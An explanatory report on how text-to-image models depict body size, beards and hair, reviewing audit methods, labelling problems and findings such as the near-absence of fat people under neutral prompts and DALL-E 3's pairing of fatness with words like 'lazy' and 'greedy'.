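# Body Size, Beards and Hair in AI-Generated Images: Stereotypes, Evidence and Remedies

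## What are these stereotypes, and how are they measured?

Text-to-image models produce a picture from a written description, called the prompt. The prompt "a photo of a person" does not specify the person's body size, hair length or hair texture, or whether a man has a beard, so the model fills in these features. Whatever a model draws for a feature that the prompt leaves open is its default. Researchers identify defaults with neutral prompts, which mention a person but say nothing about the feature under study. Defaults become a concern when they follow common stereotypes, for instance that fat people are lazy, that men of certain origins wear beards, or that women have long hair.

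Defaults can be very strong. *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (2026) tested Google's Gemini Flash 2.5 Image and OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5 with prompts such as "a person" and "someone". For "a person", 94 percent of GPT Image 1.5's pictures fell into the two lightest of the six skin types on the Fitzpatrick scale, which dermatologists use. Like most such studies, it measured gender and skin tone. Image generators also have defaults for weight, beards and hair, but far fewer studies have measured them.

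### From noise to a picture

Most openly available models are diffusion models or close relatives. *Operationalizing Fairness in Text-to-Image Models*, a survey by Smith, Thirugnana Sambandham and colleagues (2026), describes their three parts. A text encoder turns the prompt into a list of numbers. A large network, the backbone, uses those numbers to turn random noise into a compressed version of the image. A third component expands that version into the final picture.

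To train the backbone, developers collect captioned pictures, mostly from the web, and add random noise to the pictures. They then adjust the network until it can use the noisy picture and its caption to predict how to get back towards the clean one. Over a very large number of examples, the network learns which shapes and colours tend to go with which words. It learns what "person" means only from the pictures captioned with that word and similar words.

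Generation runs the other way. It starts from pure noise, which a number called the seed determines, and removes a little of the noise at each of a series of steps. At each step many models make one prediction with the prompt and one without it, and exaggerate the difference. Chakraborty, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Strike a POSE*, give the rule, which in words is:

guided prediction = prediction without prompt + λ × (prediction with prompt − prediction without prompt)

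When λ is 1, the model follows the prompted prediction. Larger values push the image harder towards whatever distinguishes pictures with that prompt from pictures in general, which reduces variety. The early steps fix the layout and the later ones fill in detail. A new seed gives a new person. Auditors often keep the same seed and change one word of the prompt, so that word is the only cause of any difference between the two pictures.

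Following prompts more accurately does not rid a model of its defaults, because a neutral prompt leaves the trait in question unspecified. *IMPLICIT-Bench* (2026) scores stereotyped content under neutral prompts on a scale from 0 to 5. OpenAI's GPT Image 2 matched its prompts in 99.6 percent of images and scored 3.49, while Stable Diffusion 3, a 2024 model, matched them in 77.9 percent and scored 3.22. The small gap between the two bias scores deserves little weight because another AI model did the scoring, but the newer model clearly still had defaults.

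### Missing, typecast or all alike

An audit is a study in which researchers generate many images from fixed prompts, label them and count what appears. Audits of how people look in the images check for three faults, and a model can have any one without the others. The numbers in the following examples are invented.

A group can be missing, or nearly missing, from a model's images. Suppose 30 percent of a town's adults are fat, but a model asked for 200 pictures of "a person" from that town draws only 4 fat people. Fat people then make up 2 percent of the pictures, compared with 30 percent of the town's adults.

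A group can also appear mainly in response to certain words in a prompt. Another model draws fat people in 30 percent of its pictures, matching their share of the town's population. But they appear in 55 of 100 pictures of "a greedy person" and only 5 of 100 pictures of "a generous person". The overall share is accurate, but the model links fatness with greed, which is demeaning. Only trait prompts, which name a quality of character or a status but no physical feature, will reveal this link.

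Another kind of stereotyping is homogenisation, which means drawing the members of a group as more alike than they are. Suppose 40 in 100 men in a country have beards, and a model also gives beards to 40 of the 100 men it draws from that country. All 40 drawn beards are black, full and chest-length, but only 10 of the real ones are full, and the rest are stubble, goatees or close trims. An auditor who records only "beard" or "no beard" would miss this difference because the two rates match.

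### How an audit works

An audit's choice of prompts limits what it can find. Warren, Weiss and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding Fatphobia*, used the template "photo of a person who is" followed by one of forty words, arranged in twenty opposed pairs such as "lazy" and "diligent". They took the words from scholarship on moral stereotypes about weight, so their audit tests for a known prejudice and would probably miss an unexpected one. *Generative AI Produces and Transmits Beauty Bias* (2026) describes prompts that used every combination of 14 words for nationality or ethnicity, two for sex and eight occupations, tested on 27 systems released between 2022 and 2026. Further prompts left out one of these terms to show what each system supplied by default.

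The auditor then decides how many images to generate. Warren and colleagues asked DALL-E 3, an OpenAI model from 2023, for 100 pictures per word, 4,000 in all. If none of 100 pictures shows a fat person, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 percent, by the usual statistical rule of thumb. The beauty audit requested five pictures per combination, which is plenty for averages over its 51,300 images but too few to show much about, say, Korean pharmacists in a single system. Some requests also return no image, and the pictures that do come back may differ from the ones a filter stopped. DALL-E 3's filters blocked many requests with words like "lazy" until the script ran again, and in *IMPLICIT-Bench* Google's Nano Banana 2 returned nothing for 21 percent of requests, mostly those on race, religion and profession.

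Most of the problems in measuring these stereotypes come from labelling the images. Warren and colleagues had four people rate every figure from 1 to 10 against a row of drawn bodies, from extremely thin to extremely fat, and averaged the four ratings. They counted 1–2 as underweight, 3–5 as normal, 6–7 as overweight and 8–10 as obese. The main advantage of this method is that people can judge the whole body, including clothes and posture. But it is slow, and the results depend on the raters, who in this study came from the research group and presumably knew what the study was about. The results also depend on where the categories begin and end. For example, the heaviest figure generated for the word "good" averaged 5.75 and still counted as normal.

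In *Consistency and Accuracy of CelebA Attribute Values*, Wu, Bezold and colleagues (2022) had two annotators label the same 1,000 faces from CelebA, a collection of some 200,000 celebrity photographs with forty yes-or-no labels each. The annotators disagreed about "no beard" on 34 faces, about "chubby" on 110 and about "wavy hair" on 299. Beards caused the least disagreement of the three, but they are harder to label in more detail. *Logical Consistency and Greater Descriptive Power for Facial Hair Attribute Learning* (2023) lists the difficulties: the length varies across one beard, part of the beard is out of sight, and annotators differ on where the chin ends. The researchers had to define the chin area by vertical lines down from the outer corners of the eyes.

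Classifiers, programs that learn to assign labels from examples, are faster but reproduce the errors in their examples. Wu and colleagues checked a sample of CelebA's labels and found that 39 percent of the faces labeled as bearded had no beard. Accuracy figures can also make a classifier look better than it is. In *Bias Analysis in Unconditional Image Generative Models*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier on CelebA that was 95.3 percent accurate for "chubby". Yet only 62 percent of the faces it called chubby carried that label, and it found only 60 percent of the faces that did. These figures imply that about 6 percent of the faces were labeled "chubby", so a classifier that never applied the label would have been about 94 percent accurate.

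Zhang and colleagues point to a further weakness in classifiers, which give each image a score and use a cut-off to turn it into yes or no. When many images score close to the cut-off, a slight change in the images changes the answer for many of them. In their experiments with image generators that took no prompt, the average shift between training data and output was at least 3.25 percentage points for such attributes, and as little as 0.71 points for the others. The sensitive attributes included "no beard", "straight hair" and "wavy hair", but not "chubby". An apparent change in the number of beards may therefore be partly due to where the cut-off was set.

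Vision-language models, which take an image as input and write text about it, now do much of the labelling. In *Can Vision-Language Models Replace Human Annotators*, Lu and Zhong (2024) estimate that 40,000 labels cost about 4 dollars with a model, against 530 to 2,420 dollars for human work. The model they used, LLaVA-NeXT, agreed with CelebA's labels on 94.9 percent of faces for "chubby", 91.9 percent for "no beard" and 60.8 percent for "wavy hair". Never labelling a face "chubby" would again agree with CelebA at least as often. Of the 51 faces in dispute, human reviewers sided with the original label on 37. Vision-language models have improved since 2024, so these rates may not hold for current models.

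Prejudice in the labelling model is harder to dismiss. In *Uncovering Bias in Large Vision-Language Models at Scale with Counterfactuals*, Howard, Fraser and colleagues (2024) found that such models described pictures of fat people with words such as "lazy", "sedentary" and "unmotivated". If an auditor asks such a model whether the person in a picture looks lazy, the answer may reflect the model's prejudice more than the picture. Chakraborty and colleagues guard against this by telling their labeller to describe only what is visible, to write "the person" throughout and never to infer gender, personality or competence. These instructions help with loaded words but don't ensure that the labeller judges body size correctly, so an audit also needs a sample of human labels to check against.

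The last step is to compare the result with a baseline, the distribution one might have expected. Zhang and colleagues define bias as the share of images with an attribute minus that attribute's share in the chosen baseline. Warren and colleagues found that 3.4 percent of the people DALL-E 3 drew were fat. The table compares that figure with three baselines, the last of which is invented.

| Baseline | Fat people in the baseline | Bias of the 3.4 percent count |
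|---|---|---|
| Adults in the United States | 73% | −69.6 points |
| Equal shares of fat people and others | 50% | −46.6 points |
| A set of training pictures (invented) | 3% | +0.4 points |

DALL-E 3 left out nearly all fat people when measured against the population, but it closely matched the invented training set, so by that baseline any complaint would be about the training images. Some of the gap to the population may come from labelling, because the national figure is based on weight and height, and a clothed adult just over the clinical line for overweight could easily look average to a rater. Labelling could hardly account for 70 points, though. Which baseline a model should match is a question of values, and Smith and colleagues found that studies rarely justify their choice.

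### Weight stigma and the words for it

Psychologists use the term weight stigma for devaluing people because of their body size. It includes beliefs about character, above all that fat people are lazy, greedy or lacking in willpower, and it affects how they fare in classrooms, job interviews and pay. A 2022 study by Charlesworth and Banaji, cited by Warren and colleagues, found that implicit weight bias (quick, automatic associations) fell by only about 1 percent in a decade in which other biases fell considerably. Because the stigma ties a moral judgement to a visible trait, a picture can convey it without a caption.

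People disagree about which words to use for body size. "Overweight" and "obese" are clinical categories, which doctors define by body mass index, a person's weight in kilograms divided by the square of their height in metres. Critics object that "overweight" implies there is a correct weight and that "obese" treats body size as a medical condition. Warren and colleagues add that the index was developed from data on white men and works less well for other people, though they use its categories because no other scale is better known. Scholars in fat studies and many activists prefer "fat" as a plain description, like "tall". In *How Body Standards are Embedded in Generative AI Image Models*, Sobey pairs it with "straight-size", for bodies that are not fat. Some researchers keep the clinical words because many people still hear "fat" as an insult.

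### What fairness research has looked at

Most research on fairness in image models has studied traits other than body size, beards and hair. In *Survey of Bias In Text-to-Image Generation*, Wan, Subramonian and colleagues (2024) reviewed 36 papers and sorted them under gender, skin tone and "geo-culture", meaning the portrayal of countries and cultures. Gender appeared in 32 of the papers, 23 of which dealt with occupations, such as whether a model draws a doctor as a man. Only six covered geo-culture. Smith and colleagues, whose survey covers work up to 2025, found that audits still centred on gender, race or skin tone, age and occupation, with scattered studies of disability and personality traits. Neither survey treats weight, facial hair or hairstyle as a separate category, and Warren and colleagues wrote in 2025 that no earlier study had examined weight bias in AI-generated images.

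Hair and beards enter many audits indirectly, because labellers rely on them to decide whether a figure is a man or a woman. Chakraborty and colleagues explicitly record hair length and facial hair as signs that the model has drawn the gender the user asked for, and leave both out of their bias score. This is sensible for a study of who works and who poses for the camera, but it means a model that gave every woman long hair would not score worse for it.

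## What body sizes do image models draw, unprompted and on request?

The evidence on body size comes from a handful of studies that looked at it directly, several of them by psychologists, physicians and social scientists. Audits don't capture it indirectly, because labellers don't need it to tell a man from a woman. Most of the studies found very few fat people when the prompt left body size open. The main exceptions are prompts that evoke a particular kind of person, such as an elderly politician.

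### Athletes and everyone else

Delaney Thibodeau, a researcher at the University of Toronto, led a study of 300 pictures from Midjourney, DALL-E and Stable Diffusion, published in *Psychology of Popular Media* in 2025. University Affairs' *AI bots push beauty stereotypes* quotes two neutral prompts, "a full-body portrait photo image of a female" and the same phrase with "male", which produced 120 pictures. Asking for the full body helps because weight is hard to judge from a head and shoulders. Other prompts asked for athletes. When the prompt asked only for an athlete, 90 percent of the figures were men, according to the University of Toronto's *New KPE study investigates the ideal body, according to AI* (2025).

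In *How AI's distorted body ideals could contribute to body dysmorphia*, Thibodeau, Sabiston and Gollish (2026) recorded body fat and muscularity separately, since a thin person is not necessarily muscular. They also noted age, race, clothing, exposed skin, visible disabilities and signs of conventional attractiveness, such as clear skin and symmetrical features. They report that 87.5 percent of the female figures were thin, while 68.4 percent of the male figures were lean and 54.2 percent were muscular. Among the athletes, 98.4 percent were lean and 93.4 percent were muscular.

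The figures for men and women probably mix athletes with everyone else, which makes the non-athletes look leaner than they were. The percentages fit 120 pictures of each sex, half of them athletes. For example, 54.2 percent is 65 pictures out of 120, but it doesn't match any whole number of pictures out of 60 or 150. If so, 82 of the 120 men were lean. About 59 of those would have been athletes, which leaves about 23 lean men among the 60 non-athletes, or 38 percent. If "thin" and "lean" both mean low body fat, the same calculation gives about 46 thin women among 60 non-athletes, or 77 percent. These are estimates from rounded percentages, but they fit the account in University Affairs, which describes only the female figures as overwhelmingly thin.

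Most of the ordinary men were probably not lean, and those men must nearly all have had average builds. Thibodeau and colleagues write that no images showed larger bodies, and a few paragraphs later that people with body fat were "largely absent", which leaves room for a few exceptions. They also write that the non-athletes varied more in size than the athletes did, but their sizes seem to have ranged only from thin to average.

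*The 'Ideal' Body According to AI*, a smaller study of the same three generators, found even leaner bodies. Half of its 48 images showed athletes, all of whom had low or very low body fat. So did 95.6 percent of the non-athletes, a difference that chance could easily produce. The athletes were more muscular, with 91.7 percent coded as highly muscular, compared with 37.5 percent of the non-athletes. The share of non-athletes with low body fat is far above the roughly 58 percent implied by the larger study's numbers. This may be because the sample had only 24 non-athletes, or because coders drew the line between "low" and "average" in different places. The coding therefore makes a good deal of difference to how thin the default body appears, but not to the finding that fat people are nearly absent.

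The images of athletes are also homogenised. Many real athletes are lean, so a high share of lean figures is not an error in itself. But athletes also include shot-putters, rugby forwards, heavyweight wrestlers and many larger amateur runners and swimmers. If 98.4 percent of the drawn athletes are lean, the models draw nearly everyone with a build that is common in some sports.

### Patients

Lecturers and publishers already use generated pictures of patients in slides and articles, and showing a patient with the wrong kind of body can mislead students about who gets a disease. *Demographic inaccuracies and biases in the depiction of patients by artificial intelligence* (Wiegand, Jung and colleagues, 2025) tested Adobe Firefly, Microsoft's Bing Image Generator, Meta's Imagine and Midjourney in February and October 2024. The researchers used the prompt "Photo of the face of a patient with",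 followed by one of 29 diseases, and aimed for 80 pictures per disease from each generator. The generators refused some requests, so the final set had 9,060 pictures.

Twelve researchers with medical training rated the faces. Two of them independently classified each face as underweight, normal weight or overweight, and a third joined in when they disagreed. The table gives the results in percent. The underweight column is 100 minus the other two, so it may be off by a point because of rounding.

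| Source | Normal weight | Overweight | Underweight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adobe Firefly | 96 | 3 | 1 |
| Bing Image Generator | 88 | 5 | 7 |
| Meta Imagine | 93 | 4 | 3 |
| Midjourney | 93 | 3 | 4 |
| General population | 63 | 32 | 5 |

Taken together, these generators drew underweight patients about as often as such people occur in the population, and the people missing from their images were nearly all heavier. In Warren's audit of DALL-E 3, by contrast, 24 percent of the images showed underweight people, according to Fordham Now, a university news site. The two audits differ too much to compare closely, since Warren's raters saw whole bodies and Warren's prompts included words for character.

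The overweight shares look even smaller given that one of the 29 diseases was obesity. Its 80 pictures made up about 3.5 percent of each generator's total. If a generator drew every obesity patient as fat and every other patient as thin or average, raters would find about 3.5 percent overweight, and they found between 3 and 5. The list also included type 2 diabetes and heart attack, which are more common among heavier people. The overall shares don't show the results for each disease, but they suggest that the generators drew few fat patients with anything except obesity, unless they also drew many of the obesity patients as thin or average, which would be a worse failure.

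The population figures come from the World Health Organization and describe people in general, not people with these 29 diseases. Wiegand and colleagues compared the pictures with data on real patients for age, sex and race, but not for weight. Patients with type 2 diabetes are heavier on average than the public, so the true gap for them is probably wider than the table shows. The gap is probably narrower for tuberculosis, which often causes weight loss. If the pictures were compared with the 73 percent figure for American adults instead, the shortfall would be more than twice as large.

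A more serious weakness is that the raters saw only faces. They agreed closely, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.842, where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. But close agreement doesn't show that their ratings were accurate, and Wiegand and colleagues warn that the shape of a face may not match a person's body mass index. Some people whose faces were rated "normal" might have been rated overweight in a full-length picture. That could explain part of the gap, though probably not the drop from 32 percent to about 4.

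Wiegand and colleagues also compared weight between groups in pictures generated for 15 stigmatised diseases. Bing and Meta drew people of colour as heavier than white people, while Midjourney did the opposite. Bing and Meta also drew women as heavier than men, while Midjourney drew them as lighter. However, the published test statistics for sex and weight in Bing and Meta are identical, to the third decimal, to those for sex and age. One of the two sets is probably a copying error, so the claim that these two generators drew women as heavier needs checking. The audit shows no weight pattern shared by all four generators.

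### Prompts that bring heavier bodies with them

Image models sometimes draw fat people without being asked to. For *Hidden Bias in the Machine*, Porikli and Porikli (2025) generated about 16,000 images on 160 topics with two openly available models, Stable Diffusion 1.5 (2022) and Flux-1 (2024). People labelled the figures as underweight, average or overweight. In Stable Diffusion 1.5, 26 percent of the figures were overweight when the prompt named an emotion, whether happy or unhappy. For prompts about families, the share was 17 percent when the description was positive and 22 percent when it was negative.

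Prompts about political or religious outlook produced the highest percentages of overweight figures. The table shows these percentages next to the percentages of figures that labellers judged to be seniors.

| Person named in the prompt | Stable Diffusion 1.5: overweight | Stable Diffusion 1.5: seniors | Flux-1: overweight | Flux-1: seniors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Democrat | 0 | 74 | 40 | 10 |
| Republican | 26 | 74 | 100 | 100 |
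| Fascist | 30 | 100 | 50 | 80 |
| Communist | 50 | 88 | 90 | 70 |
| Religious person | 22 | 84 | 70 | 100 |

Every Republican that Flux-1 drew was overweight, but the sample was probably small. All the Flux-1 percentages in the table are multiples of ten, and the other age percentages for these prompts are multiples of five, which suggests about 20 labelled pictures per prompt. The Stable Diffusion percentages seem to be based on about 50 pictures per prompt. The labels were also coarse and, as Porikli and Porikli acknowledge, subjective.

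Age partly explains this. Political words seem to produce images of elderly men in suits, and older men are more often heavy than men in their twenties. But in Stable Diffusion 1.5, the Democrats and Republicans were equally old, and only the Republicans were ever overweight. Something besides age must explain that difference, perhaps a stereotype about politics or the photographs of a few well-known politicians.

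The same link between age and weight may help explain why neutral prompts yield so few fat people. *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* tested GPT Image 1.5 and Gemini Flash 2.5 Image in January 2026 and found that the average estimated ages of their figures were 31.7 and 26.5, respectively. Children and old people hardly appeared. A model that draws almost everyone between 20 and 35 would show a smaller share of fat people than the adult population has, even if it drew every age group accurately. This could explain only a modest part of the shortfall, because many people in their twenties and thirties are fat.

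These results fit together if body size depends on the kind of pictures the model associates with a prompt. In that case, "a person" or "a female" brings up young adults like those common in fashion and advertising, while "a communist" brings up old statesmen. An audit that used only the first kind of prompt would conclude that the model could hardly draw fat people, and one that used only the second might conclude that it drew too many, so neither would describe the model's output as a whole.

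### Asking for a fat person

Aisha Sobey's *The thinness of GenAI* (*AI and Ethics*, 2025) compares images generated with and without a requested body size. The study covers 649 images from nine free-to-use models. Sobey combined an audit with critical visual analysis (a close reading of how each picture presents its subject) and reflexive thematic analysis, in which the researcher groups recurring features into themes and reflects on how their own position shapes the grouping.

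None of the nine models in Sobey's study drew a fat or disabled person unless the prompt asked for a larger body. This is strong evidence about the models as a group but weaker evidence about any one of them, because the study averages only 72 images per model, and some of those came from prompts that specified a larger body. Even if a model drew no fat people in 72 neutral pictures, its true rate could still be about 4 percent. Sobey's finding is therefore compatible with Warren's 3.4 percent for DALL-E 3 and with the few overweight faces in the patient audit.

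Images from prompts that asked for a larger body had fewer positive facial expressions and more mistakes and anomalies than images from prompts that did not mention size. Some also broke the content guidelines of the models that produced them. A user who asks for a fat teacher may get one who is unsmiling, or a picture with a visible error, while a colleague who asks for "a teacher" may get a cheerful thin one. An audit that checked only whether a fat person appeared on request would miss these problems.

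The findings that required less judgement deserve more weight. Raters can agree fairly easily on whether a figure is smiling, but less easily on whether a picture has an anomaly, particularly if they expect to find anomalies in one set of pictures. Hiding the prompts would not fully blind raters, because the body size gives the prompt away. A second team could still usefully check the anomaly finding by counting extra fingers and merged limbs in the two sets.

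Dinkar, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Erasing 'Ugly' from the Internet*, suspected that image models would tend not to draw features that people consider unattractive, even when the prompt named them. To test this, they asked GPT-4, a language model, for positive, negative and neutral adjectives for parts of the face, skin and body, and combined the answers with "man", "woman" and "non-binary person" to make 1,496 prompts. One prompt, labelled "negative", asked for an overweight woman, with "excessively heavy" in brackets.

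They gave the prompts to two openly available models, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large and F-Lite, a smaller model from the image company Freepik. Each model received every prompt in two forms, once nearly as written and once expanded by a language model into a longer description. With four pictures per prompt, this produced 5,984 pictures. Sixty women and non-binary people in the United Kingdom, all regular users of social media, then rated 1,200 of them. Three people scored each picture on how well it matched its prompt, from 1 (no match) to 6 (perfect match).

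On average, pictures from positive, negative and neutral prompts matched their prompts about equally well, with differences small enough to be due to chance. If the models were erasing "ugly" features, the pictures from negative prompts should have matched worse. Gender made a clearer difference, and so did the combination of gender and prompt type. Pictures of women from negative prompts matched best, about half a point better than pictures of men from negative prompts. Dinkar and colleagues had predicted the opposite for women, and they concluded that they could not settle whether the models erase "ugly" features.

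The direction of that surprising result may need checking. The team calculated the differences with the statistics package statsmodels, which normally subtracts the first group's average from the second's. If the published table follows that order, its minus signs mean that women from negative prompts matched worst, as the team had expected. The finding that negative prompts did not matter on average would hold either way, because it comes from a separate test.

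Some requested features clearly failed to appear. A request for a woman with narrow lips produced women with arguably fuller lips than requested. Some of the men meant to have deep wrinkles had none. None of the four pictures meant to show a man with a hooked nose did so, and one showed a man with horns. These examples are hand-picked, and the raters agreed only moderately about how well pictures matched the prompts. But the examples show that a model can fail to follow a plain request about someone's appearance, and that an average score across hundreds of prompts can hide such failures.

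The study settles little about body size because its negative prompts mixed weight with noses, ears, hair and skin, and Dinkar and colleagues did not report a separate score for weight. A model that drew fat people perfectly on request but failed at hooked noses could have the same average as a model that did the reverse.

Their ratings do help interpret one of Sobey's findings. Raters placed 22 percent of the pictures in the upper half of a scale for nudity and sexualised content, although none of the prompts tried to get round a safety filter. Freepik had trained F-Lite only on pictures marked as safe for work. Unwanted sexual content is evidently common in openly available models across many kinds of prompts about appearance. To show that asking for a larger body makes rule-breaking pictures more likely, a study needs to compare those prompts with otherwise identical ones that leave size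 out, as Sobey set out to do.

### Refusals and recommended settings

A model may also decline a request. Wiegand and colleagues had wanted to include OpenAI's DALL-E, Google's Gemini and Stability AI's Stable Diffusion in their study, but found that the companies' rules prohibited pictures of patients. Of the four generators that accepted such prompts, Adobe Firefly refused to draw patients with HIV infection or liver cirrhosis, and Bing stopped after drawing 20 people with substance use disorder, probably because of a software update. All four drew patients with obesity.

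Wiegand and colleagues argue that blocking pictures of stigmatised conditions may add to the stigma by treating patients as unfit to be shown. They would prefer a generator to flag such a request and then ask whether the user wants the disease's features shown accurately, or supply precise medical data. However, a company that cannot stop its model from producing degrading pictures of a group may do less harm by producing no pictures of that group, and Sobey's results suggest that this risk is real for fat people. Still, a fat user who asks for a portrait of someone built like them and is refused may reasonably conclude that their body is considered offensive.

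The evidence on refusals is about diseases, so it can't be used to estimate how often a model refuses an ordinary request for a picture of a fat person at work or at a party. An audit of such requests should report the number of pictures requested, the number received and the number that showed the requested body size.

Developers influence bodies less visibly through the settings they recommend. Some models accept a negative prompt, a list of things the picture should not contain. It usually replaces the empty prompt in the guidance rule from the previous section, so each step moves the image away from what the list describes. People use these lists mainly to avoid common faults such as extra arms.

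Dinkar and colleagues found "distorted proportions" and "bad anatomy" in Freepik's suggested list of negative prompts for F-Lite, and "ugly" and "gross proportions" in the list for Realistic Vision, a popular model for lifelike pictures. Negative prompts name what a model should leave out, but how a model interprets these words depends on the pictures and captions it learned from. If captions tended to apply "gross proportions" to fat people, a user who pasted in the whole list to avoid extra limbs would also steer the model away from fat bodies without knowing it. This mechanism is plausible but untested. Dinkar and colleagues used no negative prompts in their own experiment and call for further analysis of the lists. An easy test would be to generate the same people from the same seeds, with and without the list, and compare their body sizes.

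### Models released in 2026

None of the body-size counts above comes from a model released in 2026. The patient pictures date from 2024, Thibodeau's and Sobey's studies appeared in 2025, and the other results concern models from 2022 to 2025. OpenAI alone has since published system cards for ChatGPT Images 2.0 in April (*System Card*, 2026) and ChatGPT Images 2.5 in September (*ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, 2026). The older figures can't be assumed to apply to these systems.

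Besides better training, the use of language models to plan images is a reason to expect changes. Images 2.0 introduced a thinking mode that, according to OpenAI, can search the web and reason its way from a basic prompt to a finished picture. Some systems also use prompt rewriting, in which a language model automatically expands or alters the user's prompt before the image is made. In either case, a language model may decide what a person looks like before drawing begins. A prompt for "a baker" might in effect become "a cheerful middle-aged baker with a round face" or "a slim young woman in a spotless apron". The default would then reflect the language model's associations with bakers as much as the image model's.

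The two-form experiment by Dinkar and colleagues is a rough test of this. Pictures made from the longer, machine-written descriptions did not differ significantly from pictures made directly from the short prompts on any of the raters' eight questions, which included age, skin tone and realism but not body size. The language models were also small by current standards, with 7 or 8 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). A much more capable language model might add more varied people, or it might describe the usual ones in more detail.

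The audits of newer models described earlier can't fill the gap, because they focused on the face. *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* took its measurements from faces. *Generative AI Produces and Transmits Beauty Bias* covers GPT Image 2 and Google's Nano Banana Pro, but its standard prompt required people to face the camera with their full face visible. Such pictures are poor evidence about bodies, for the same reason the patient portraits were.

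In the neutral-prompt audit, GPT Image 1.5 produced men 99.2 percent of the time for "a human being" but women 72.5 percent of the time for "someone", though most users would treat the two phrases as interchangeable. Gemini Flash 2.5 Image drew mostly women for both. Since a synonym can reverse the gender of the default person in one model and barely matter in another, a single phrase is not enough to establish a model's default body size. Thibodeau's prompts named the sex and used the word "portrait", and either choice might have affected the bodies drawn.

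Even so, a first check of a current model would need few pictures. If the model drew overweight people at the 32 percent rate in the patient audit's population figures, the chance of finding none among 20 independent full-length pictures would be 0.68 to the 20th power, or about 1 in 2,000. Twenty pictures for each of several neutral phrases would be enough to show whether fat people were still largely missing. It would take several hundred to tell a rate of 3 percent from one of 6, and more again to compare how the model draws fat women, fat men and fat people of different ages.

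## Which character traits do models pair with fat and thin bodies?

Prompts that describe a person as lazy, clever or greedy show which bodies a model pairs with those traits. Warren and colleagues' audit of DALL-E 3 is the most detailed test of this kind. Porikli and Porikli compared favourable and unfavourable prompts in two openly available models. Together, the results link fatness with appetite and idleness much more firmly than with bad character in general.

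### Twenty pairs of opposites

The audit rated body size on a scale from 1 (extremely thin) to 10 (extremely fat). Figures drawn for the twenty negative words averaged 3.80, compared with 3.26 for the twenty positive words. In 15 of the 20 word pairs, the figures for the negative word were heavier. About 7 percent of the 2,005 figures drawn for negative words counted as fat, compared with none of the 2,023 drawn for positive words.

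The table starts with the pair whose negative word produced the heaviest figures relative to its positive word. The third column covers only the negative words because the positive words produced no fat figures.

| Negative / positive word | Mean weight | Fat, negative word (%) | Underweight (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| gluttonous / moderate | 6.60 / 3.31 | 52 | 2 / 24 |
| immoderate / austere | 4.91 / 3.20 | 23 | 6 / 25 |
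| greedy / charitable | 4.54 / 2.94 | 12 | 0 / 57 |
| lazy / diligent | 4.58 / 3.17 | 18 | 5 / 40 |
| inept / competent | 3.88 / 3.13 | 1 | 4 / 35 |
| impure / pure | 3.24 / 2.76 | 0 | 21 / 62 |
| unintelligent / intelligent | 3.58 / 3.10 | 0 | 9 / 40 |
| undignified / civilized | 3.71 / 3.33 | 7 | 18 / 17 |
| sloppy / put-together | 3.63 / 3.27 | 5 | 14 / 28 |
| sinful / virtuous | 3.61 / 3.31 | 0 | 6 / 28 |
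| immoral / moral | 3.71 / 3.42 | 0 | 2 / 22 |
| bad / good | 3.68 / 3.39 | 0 | 7 / 28 |
| irrational / rational | 3.49 / 3.20 | 0 | 11 / 34 |
| undisciplined / disciplined | 3.80 / 3.58 | 3 | 11 / 14 |
| unhealthy / healthy | 3.38 / 3.22 | 14 | 54 / 46 |
| weak-willed / strong-willed | 3.58 / 3.60 | 1 | 17 / 19 |
| disgusting / clean | 3.31 / 3.39 | 0 | 26 / 21 |
| gross / refined | 3.09 / 3.18 | 2 | 45 / 29 |
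| ungodly / godly | 3.18 / 3.35 | 0 | 25 / 18 |
| poor / wealthy | 2.47 / 3.31 | 0 | 87 / 20 |

The scenes reflected the same judgements. DALL-E 3 typically showed lazy people on couches with too much food and diligent people working or exercising. Many of the greedy and immoderate people were overeating or hoarding money, while the charitable and austere ones were praying or doing community service.

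The count of zero fat people for positive words depends slightly on the cutoff for "fat". The published numbers imply that only averages of 6 or more counted as fat, and the heaviest people generated for "good" and "strong-willed" averaged 5.75. Rounding to the nearest whole number would have counted at least two of the 2,023 people as fat. That share would still be tiny compared with 7 percent.

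### Five words, most of the fat people

Five negative words produced 119 of the 138 fat figures in the audit, or 86 percent: "gluttonous" (52), "immoderate" (23), "lazy" (18), "unhealthy" (14) and "greedy" (12). The other fifteen negative words produced 19 fat figures among about 1,500, or 1.3 percent. Nine of those words, including "sinful", "immoral", "bad" and "unintelligent", produced none.

Fordham University's news article about the study gives "greedy" and "immoral" as examples of words that tended to produce images of overweight people. "Greedy" is a fair example, but the heaviest of the 101 immoral figures averaged 5.00, which is within the normal range.

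DALL-E 3 made 18 percent of the lazy figures and 12 percent of the greedy ones fat, but none of the diligent or charitable ones. These results are better evidence of prejudice than those for "gluttonous", since a lazy person may eat very little and a greedy one may want only money, whereas "gluttonous" means eating too much. Warren and colleagues accept that "gluttonous" is a weak test, but argue that the pictures may still exaggerate how far overeating explains fatness. "Immoderate" means nearly the same as "gluttonous", and "unhealthy" describes a state that many people associate with weight.

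A few pairs also account for most of the difference in average weight. It falls from 0.54 to about 0.40 without "gluttonous" and "moderate", and to about 0.18 without the four pairs at the top of the table. The median difference across all twenty pairs is 0.3 of a step on the scale, which few viewers would notice between two pictures.

In Warren and colleagues' study, DALL-E 3 often drew fat people for words about taking too much or doing too little, but hardly ever for words about wickedness. These results support a narrower claim than their conclusion that the model reinforces a cultural link between fatness and moral depravity.

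### Thin bodies and words of praise

The association between thinness and positive words holds for more of the words on the list. About 30 percent of the figures generated for positive words were underweight, compared with 18 percent for negative words. "Poor" alone accounted for nearly a quarter of the underweight figures for negative words. Without "poor" and "wealthy", the shares are about 31 and 15 percent.

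In 14 of the 20 pairs, DALL-E 3 generated more underweight figures for the positive word than for the negative one. The underweight share was 40 percent for "intelligent" and 9 percent for "unintelligent", 35 percent for "competent" and 4 percent for "inept", and 34 percent for "rational" and 11 percent for "irrational". The images for these six words included only one fat figure, so an audit that counted only fat people would have found no weight stereotype about intelligence.

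The cut-off matters more for thin figures than for fat ones. The lightest lazy figure averaged 2.75, yet 5 percent of the lazy figures counted as underweight. A figure can average 2.75 when three of its four raters choose 3, the start of the normal range, so some of the "underweight" figures were probably just slim. This weakens the contrast that Warren and colleagues draw between the audit's 24 percent and the 1.6 percent of American adults who are underweight. It affects comparisons between words less, because the same cut-off applied to all of them.

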